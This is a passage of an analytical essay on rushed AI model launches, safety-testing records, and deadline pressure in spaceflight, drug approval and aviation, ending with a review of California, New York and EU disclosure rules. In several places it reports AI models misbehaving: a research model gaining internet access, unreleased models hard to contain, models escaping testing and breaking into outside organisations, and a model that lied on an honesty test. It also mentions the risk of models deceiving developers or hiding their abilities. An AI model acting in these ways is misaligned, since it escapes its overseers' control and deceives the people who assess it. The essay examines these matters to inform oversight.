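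The explicit approval may matter most in the long run, because it should leave a record of who accepted or overruled a tester's objection. But it could easily become a formality, especially if the approver saw only a summary as mild as "slightly off".

OpenAI's account calls for some caution because the company wrote it after the public complaints, when it had reason to present its mistake as an honest judgement on mixed evidence. Such an account can make a hurried meeting sound like careful deliberation. However, OpenAI volunteered that it had launched despite testers' concerns, which is uncomfortable for a company to disclose. It also published the account within a week, while the people involved still remembered the discussion and could have contradicted it. The account is probably accurate in outline. The testers' original notes and the time of the decision would show whether anyone considered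 the objection for more than a few minutes.

### GPT-5.2

Claims that OpenAI staff tried to delay GPT-5.2 in December 2025 are much harder to assess, because they come from unnamed people and a request for more time isn't necessarily an objection to compressed safety testing. Staff might want time to finish testing for a dangerous ability, or just to improve the quality of the code the model writes.

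It is therefore unclear how the risk was weighed before this launch. The staff's original request for a delay would probably show which kind they wanted, and the reply would show whether an executive weighed their reasons or just repeated the launch date.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also paused work despite some disadvantage to itself. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and from 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says its frontier training now runs with no live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

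The September pause looks like a considered decision, because someone with the authority to stop the work did so for a stated reason, and the company changed its safeguards before resuming.

The two pauses are evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put speed first. They are weaker evidence about launches, because both interrupted internal work, when no customer was waiting for an announced product. The September pause also followed an obvious problem, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a test lead whose study was merely unfinished.

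### Models that may never be released

On 24 November 2026, Axios described a dispute over unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, many employees no longer believe the strongest of these models can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who say the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

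Mills cites "many employees", an impressive number beside the three people who criticised the GPT-4o tests in *The Washington Post*. Those three were looking back at a finished launch, while Mills's sources were describing an argument still in progress, so hindsight could not have altered their memories of it. But Mills reports no test results or internal documents, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff.

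The sources also fear that executives will choose profits over safety. This prediction shouldn't count as evidence that they have already done so. The companies' conduct up to that point was mixed evidence at best for it, since both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they were selling. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

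The companies have not yet made a launch decision for these models. The debate is a good sign because people inside both companies are discussing a specific danger and a real alternative before anyone has committed to a date.

One alternative under discussion is to keep the most capable models for internal use and sell only limited services built on them. That would remove the public launch date and the pressure that comes with it. But the company might then have no occasion to publish a card, even with thousands of employees using the model every day. Anthropic's spokesperson gave the central objection to relying on this approach: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company would still have to decide when its own staff could start using a model, and outsiders would have even less chance of learning how it decided.

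## Deadline pressure in spaceflight, drug approval and aviation

Most of the internal documents behind disputed AI launches are still private, but outsiders have obtained documents or data in three other fields. A presidential commission went through NASA's files after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Researchers compared the dates of American drug approvals with what later happened to the drugs. Shareholders obtained the Boeing board's documents after two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

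### The night before Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against the hot gas inside. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Cold makes the rubber stiff and slow to fill gaps in the joint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

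On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F when Challenger was due to lift off the next morning. That evening they raised their concerns with NASA in a conference call. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, later reconstructed the call from testimony.

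The call began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers explained that the coldest launch so far, with O-rings at 53°F, had the worst leak of hot gas past a first seal, leaving soot that Boisjoly described as black as coal. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. When NASA's people asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, and someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had leaked too. George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. By his own account, he may have said that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

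Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. Around 11 p.m. one of them, Joe Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it.

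Lund later told the Commission that he was used to proving to NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night he felt he had to prove that it would fail, and he changed his mind because he couldn't.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. In the discussion that night, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, compared with all four launches at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

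Nobody drew that chart in time, partly because the engineers were rushed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that Thiokol's engineers wanted a decision before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers then found mistakes in the charts, so the rushed analysis weakened the engineers' own case for delaying the launch.

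### Two readings of the same files

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch Challenger flawed and laid much of the blame on managers. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The Commission saw an overloaded schedule behind this, and its chapter on the flight rate describes how nine missions in 1985 had strained NASA, which had scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's boosters had O-ring damage, but the inspection finished four days after the review.

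The Commission looked for evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch and found none. The pressure came from commitments NASA had made to its customers and Congress. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create that pressure.

Vaughan started from much the same view. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the first volume of the Commission's report seemed to describe one. But she kept finding documents that didn't fit, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). She spent years working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA papers, along with transcripts of 160 interviews, while the Commission had three months. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

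Her explanation is a process she named the normalization of deviance. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers and managers first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it, decided that the seal could tolerate that much, and recorded it as an "acceptable risk". After the shuttle flew again and came back safely, the new level of damage became the standard for judging the next case. By 1984 the worst erosion they thought possible in one type of joint was 0.090 inches, and tests had shown that the seal would hold with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted that margin of about 5%.

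No single step looked reckless to the people taking it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had also prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference call expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. In her account, schedule pressure affected engineers and managers alike, well before anyone consciously weighed a risk, by making it seem normal to keep flying while they studied the problem.

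The two sides also interpreted some documents differently. In July 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Several members of the Commission took this to mean that he had ignored a safety rule. Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA required an extra review before each flight, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. She also found that seven of the 15 working engineers on the call had opposed the launch, and that the Commission had called only those seven to testify.

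Vaughan makes the stronger case about what people believed, because she read the decisions in the order people made them. Her claim that nobody broke any rules is harder to accept. NASA's procedures required managers to report launch constraints to the level above Marshall, and the Commission found that officials at that level apparently didn't know about this one. Mulloy testified that he had waived the constraint for Challenger too, but the Commission found no record of that waiver. Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall had entered the O-ring problem as closed, though Thiokol was still trying to fix it. Thiokol's Brian Russell, who had drafted the request to close it, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy called the entry an error. Boisjoly had a different complaint about Vaughan's account. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets," because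 he thought it left the engineers too little freedom to act.

Records may not settle such questions. Careful people read the Challenger archive, one of the largest ever assembled on a single decision, and still disagreed about whether it contained wrongdoing. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in "several inches" of properly signed readiness documents for Challenger. After the cold launch of January 1985, engineers wrote an 18-page analysis warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top review, it was a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

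Kilminster's fax similarly made the decision look more settled than it was, even though it was a genuine contemporaneous record with a name and a time on it. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, knew by 5 a.m. on launch day that some people at Thiokol had wanted to wait for warmer weather. He testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen a signed document indicating that the temperature would not matter.

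A risk decision counts as considered only if someone with the authority to wait knows what evidence is missing. Thiokol's engineers knew before the Challenger launch, but they couldn't stop it. Jesse Moore, the NASA official at the top of the launch chain, had that authority but had never heard of their objection. The booster managers in between had heard it and believed they had resolved it. The Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call where the engineers objected.

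After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the official report that compared that disaster with Challenger. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* records her warning that NASA still faced money and schedule pressures.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Challenger is a single launch, chosen because it failed, so it can't show whether deadlines generally make decisions worse. Testing that requires comparing many decisions, including ones that turned out well. American drug approvals allow this comparison because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to fixed deadlines since the early 1990s.

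Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency aims to decide by set dates. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that Congress shortened the standard limit to 10 months in 1997 and kept a 6-month limit for priority drugs. The FDA promised to meet these limits for 90% of new drugs, although no law requires it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

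Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They examined the timing of drug approvals since 1950 and found that, once the FDA had review deadlines, decisions bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

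| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. If 2% of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean about a 10% chance of withdrawal for drugs approved just before a deadline (odds of 2 to 98 become 11 to 98). Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives a range from 2.6% to 36%. Because withdrawals are rare, the study is reasonable evidence of a difference but poor evidence of its size. Carpenter's own summary for Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) gave a smaller difference, with withdrawal two to three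 times as likely. The last row of the table is the weakest evidence about safety, since a company may also drop a product because few doctors prescribe it.

CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the FDA immediately challenged the findings with its own statistics. Members of the agency's staff disputed them again in a letter to the journal that summer. Even with better data on dates, the comparison would have another problem, because drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late approval. Reviewers probably finish the straightforward applications first, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline may have been the doubtful ones from the start. If so, some of them would have caused problems however long the review lasted.

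In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also examined the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts it consults on difficult drugs, and found signs that deadlines hindered discussion late in a review. This could plausibly explain the safety problems, but it doesn't rule out that the drugs approved before deadlines were harder cases.

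Together, the studies make it more likely than not that a fixed date lowers the quality of some decisions, but they don't show that fast reviews are bad. The 2008 researchers, quoted in Psychiatric Times, thought that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews as efficient without the added risk. OpenAI makes a similar argument in defence of its automated tests.

### What a court inferred from Boeing's board papers

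Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Shareholders then sued Boeing's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery for failing to oversee safety. Such claims seldom succeed, because Delaware law requires shareholders to show bad faith, not just poor oversight. They must show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

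Delaware also lets shareholders inspect a company's records before they sue, and these shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents. In September 2021 the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, based much of her reasoning on what was missing from them. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The board had no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers briefed the directors occasionally, but mostly at their own discretion and largely about production and business. The documents suggested that after the first crash, the board was more concerned with Boeing's reputation than with whether the aircraft should keep flying.

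The court could reasonably infer from these gaps that the regular safety discussions had not taken place. A large company's board normally keeps minutes, and Boeing had every reason to hand over any that helped its directors.

The directors had asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a court has to accept the facts that the plaintiffs allege and draw every reasonable inference in their favour, so she did not decide whether the directors had broken their duty. She let the main claim against them go ahead and dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives. The directors never had to answer the inference at a trial, where they might have testified about conversations that nobody minuted. That November they settled without admitting wrongdoing, for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience of aviation safety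 and to set up an office where staff could raise concerns. The court approved the settlement in February 2022.

The ruling established that the absence of safety discussions from the relevant board records can be enough for a case to survive a motion to dismiss. It did not find that Boeing's board had ignored safety, though it is often cited as if it had.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

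As with Challenger, a fixed date for an AI launch leaves little time to consider the last evidence, and a summary can lose its warnings before it reaches the person who approves the launch. OpenAI's testers thought that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 felt "slightly off" but had no measurement to back them up. Boisjoly was in a similar position when NASA asked him for numbers. Normalization of deviance may be an even greater danger for companies that release a model every few weeks.

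Thiokol's engineers named a part, a mechanism and a temperature, and formally recommended against launching Challenger. Nobody has produced an equivalent warning about GPT-4o, so the comparison fails on that point. A developer can also withdraw a model after release, as OpenAI did with the flattering update, but NASA could not recall Challenger after launch. However, Challenger's failure was obvious within two minutes. When a chatbot harms a few of its users over several months, there is no such signal, so a company can believe for much longer that its tests were good enough.

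The drug studies are more relevant to the final review than to the tests. Companies finish their main clinical trials before they apply to the FDA, so the deadline shortens only the time for reviewing the evidence. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the time its Safety Advisory Group has to review test results. An AI launch date can shorten both testing and review, which is a reason to expect a larger effect. The FDA also makes no money from the drugs it approves, whereas an AI developer reviews a product it sells. Researchers can't yet repeat the study for AI because there are few frontier launches, most developers don't publish the dates of their tests, and there is no public register of withdrawals and warnings from which to count failures in the same way for every company.

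Of the three cases, Boeing's is the most useful for judging what missing records show, within limits. OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework to document safety decisions and make them visible to the board, so someone who searched the right files for GPT-4o and found nothing could fairly draw a conclusion like the Delaware court's. They would have to do that search first. Boeing's shareholders had the board's formal papers before they argued from the gaps in them, while the families suing OpenAI have so far cited no internal document about the test week. The Delaware judge was also considering whether directors had any system for overseeing safety over several years. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a particular model, so the board's minutes could omit a launch even if the person who approved it had weighed the risk carefully.

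## What laws and company rules require developers to write down

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025, its critics could cite only voluntary promises. California and the EU have since introduced legal requirements, and New York will follow in January 2027. These rules should make missing model cards rare, but the documents that most of them require would not show that a team had only one week to do four weeks of tests.

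### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on large developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card.

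Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so the "experimental" label would probably not have excused Google in 2025. The law makes an exception for outsiders who receive a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but this is unlikely to cover hundreds of millions of free users. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders in October 2026 is a closer case, though on a plain reading the defenders received the model to use it rather than to develop or evaluate it.

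The report the law requires must give the model's release date and the languages it supports, but not when the tests began, how long they ran or what the developer dropped from its plan. If the law had covered GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary at launch, almost three months before it released its system card. It could have accurately written that it ran a final sweep of tests before launch, without disclosing that the sweep took a week.

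SB 53 could apply to compressed testing less directly. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and must not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance. A company would break both rules if it promised in its framework to run a particular study of every model, skipped the study to meet a launch date, and then announced that it had followed the framework. But the company largely decides what to promise, and it need not promise any particular length of testing. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy, but sets no minimum standard for that review.

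Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which may be much less than a launch delay would cost. An earlier version of the bill set a $10 million maximum and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Losing the audits matters more here, because an auditor with the test plan and logs could have noticed a shortened test.

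The law's protections for employees may reveal more than the published reports. If staff who assess or manage the gravest risks tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a serious catastrophic danger, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with anyone it accuses. A tester's objection through this channel would be dated, and senior people would have to see it. These rules would have been little help to someone worried about self-harm in May 2024, because the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

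### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to follow California's law closely, and the amended text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), has almost the same launch report and the same ban on misleading statements. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

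As written, the Act would reveal little beyond a missing card. However, it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could therefore ask for the start and end dates of each test without a new law. It might choose not to, since the Act's own examples are about incidents and frameworks. But the department also supervises banks, and bank regulators already expect a record when a bank uses a model before validation is complete.

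### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, written by the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, explains this arrangement. A developer that signs the Code must finish a full assessment of a model's "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms, before placing it on the EU market.

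The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes much closer than either state law to requiring records of how a developer weighed the risk. It calls for a Model Report that includes "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks and states the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced the decision.

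The Code requires a developer to describe the "access and other resources" it gave to its own testers and to outside ones. The appendix that suggests 20 business days for most evaluations lists time among those resources, along with computing and staff. A developer that allowed only five days should therefore have to disclose that, although the Code doesn't explicitly require the description to include dates.

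Developers are to send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, "by the time they place a model on the market". They may take up to 15 more business days if the office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification and the account of the decision, but the test results can come later. This order is useful because the company has to give its reasons before it knows how the launch will turn out. It could still tidy up its description of the tests in the extra time, so an investigator would want the original logs.

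The record-keeping rules are weaker than they first appear. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after launch. They must also keep track of "key decisions", but this duty is in a separate paragraph, and the ten-year period doesn't clearly apply to it. They don't have to store the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but it also lets someone choose and explain the records after the outcome is known. The drafters saw a similar danger with incidents and warned that information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns that something has gone wrong.

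The Code also names public mental health among the risks a developer should consider. It requires the developer to report within 10 days if it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model led to a death. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not normally require a report for a single suicide.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due at launch | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments | Full or interim report to the AI Office |
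| Reasons for going ahead | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Length of testing | Not required | Not required, but the state office might add it | Implied by the duty to describe testers' resources |
| Objections from staff | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

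Under the Code, developers need to publish only a summary of what they send the AI Office, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The regulator could therefore learn that a test was compressed without journalists or bereaved families finding out.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose the fines in the table, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, a 3% fine would be $600 million, an amount comparable to the cost of a delay. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access to a model can include "all levels of access granted to employees". In urgent cases the Commission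 can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To investigate a hurried launch, the office would mainly need the power to demand documents, since the test plan and the dates of the test runs are recorded separately from the model.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, and followed incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations.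 The office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over them. The cases will test the office's powers, but they concern models that escaped during testing, not testing cut short to meet a launch date.

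The EU AI Office probably doesn't have enough staff to look for compressed tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The office may be most likely to learn of a shortened test from someone inside the company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool that people who work with AI developers can use to report violations.

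### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about what a company's own rule meant. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cyberattack risk. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop a model at that level from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without them.

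OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and based its view that the model lacked this ability on substitute tests and "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group".

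OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule only when it launched the model that needed it. Expert judgement is a reasonable way to decide when no good test exists, and a company may know what it meant by a badly worded rule. But a Safety Advisory Group note giving OpenAI's reading, dated before anyone knew the model would be rated High, would be much better evidence than a clarification at launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supported SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says the safety commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

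Good faith might not be a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for the separate violation of failing to follow the framework. OpenAI could also have amended the rule before the launch, and the law would then have required it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

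The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher's account, written in late March or later, mentions no enforcement action, so at that point it was still unsettled what the law requires of a company with an unclear framework.

Nobody alleged that OpenAI had rushed these tests. If OpenAI had, SB 53 would have revealed little, because the company did not have to publish when the Safety Advisory Group met, what the group read or whether any member disagreed.

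A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar case under it today would be easier to bring than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

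### The companies' own rules in late 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 rules include staged reviews and safety cases, which create several occasions for a written decision. Dated copies of these decisions would show whether reviewers had weeks or hours between stages. But a safety case is an argument for going ahead, so it may include a colleague's objection only as a point the author has already answered.

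Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53's duty to follow a framework did not prevent this because the pledge was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic made the change openly, and had earlier praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon transparency practices.

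Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The new policy's Risk Reports require a written reason for going ahead and remove some of the incentive to find a low score.

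Google DeepMind gives its written reasons in a safety case, which it requires once a model reaches a critical capability level. The latest version of its framework compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is from September 2025.

This trigger and OpenAI's thresholds share a serious weakness. The company must give its fullest explanation only after tests have found a dangerous ability. Hurried tests tend to understate what a model can do, so they can also remove the duty to explain the launch. The EU Code largely avoids this problem by requiring a justification for every model it covers.

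The companies' published rules seem more likely to require a record of the reasons for a decision than a record of dissent. The Code is not much better on dissent. It lists open "challenge of decisions" as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but it doesn't require developers to record who challenged a decision or how anyone responded.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside a company might see a shortened test plan that the card leaves out. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

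The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks better suited to detecting compressed testing than OpenAI's, because someone with an employee's access may come across the schedule and complaints about it. An evaluator at OpenAI who has agreed to assess monitoring may never have reason to ask for a test plan. METR still has less authority than bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

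It is also unclear how freely staff can talk to evaluators. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed its account, and one said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. SB 53's special protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain colleagues, but does not mention outside evaluators.

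### The case against more record-keeping

Developers have some good reasons to resist writing more down. Records take time, which is scarcest in the last weeks before a launch, when the people who would write them are also running tests and reading results. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the EU Code in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to reporting duties and to promises of time and support for outside evaluators. It called those promises "far beyond the still-evolving norms" and proposed that developers update their reports only after major changes in a model's risk.

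Staff may also write records defensively, or produce ones as uninformative as Challenger's signed readiness documents. If they expect a lawyer to read their notes, they may write vaguely or call instead. Their worry is reasonable because a careful memo can hurt a company in court, so a rule meant to encourage careful thought could penalize the most careful company.

Another objection is that testing changes too fast for fixed rules. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is arguably a strength, because legislators can't yet say what good practice is. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

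These objections are strongest against long reports. The most useful records take very little work, since software already logs test runs and a team can list its dropped tests on one page. Ball's argument is no reason to leave out test dates, because a law can require them without specifying the test. A nervous author also has less room to be vague when recording dates and checkpoint identifiers than when writing a narrative.

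The legal exposure that records create is harder to address. Confidentiality would help, and California already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law. Companies might write more candidly if their risk memos could never be used against them in court, but that protection would go too far, because someone harmed by a launch may have no other way to prove that the company knew of the danger. Keeping no record also carries legal risk, as it did for Boeing's directors.
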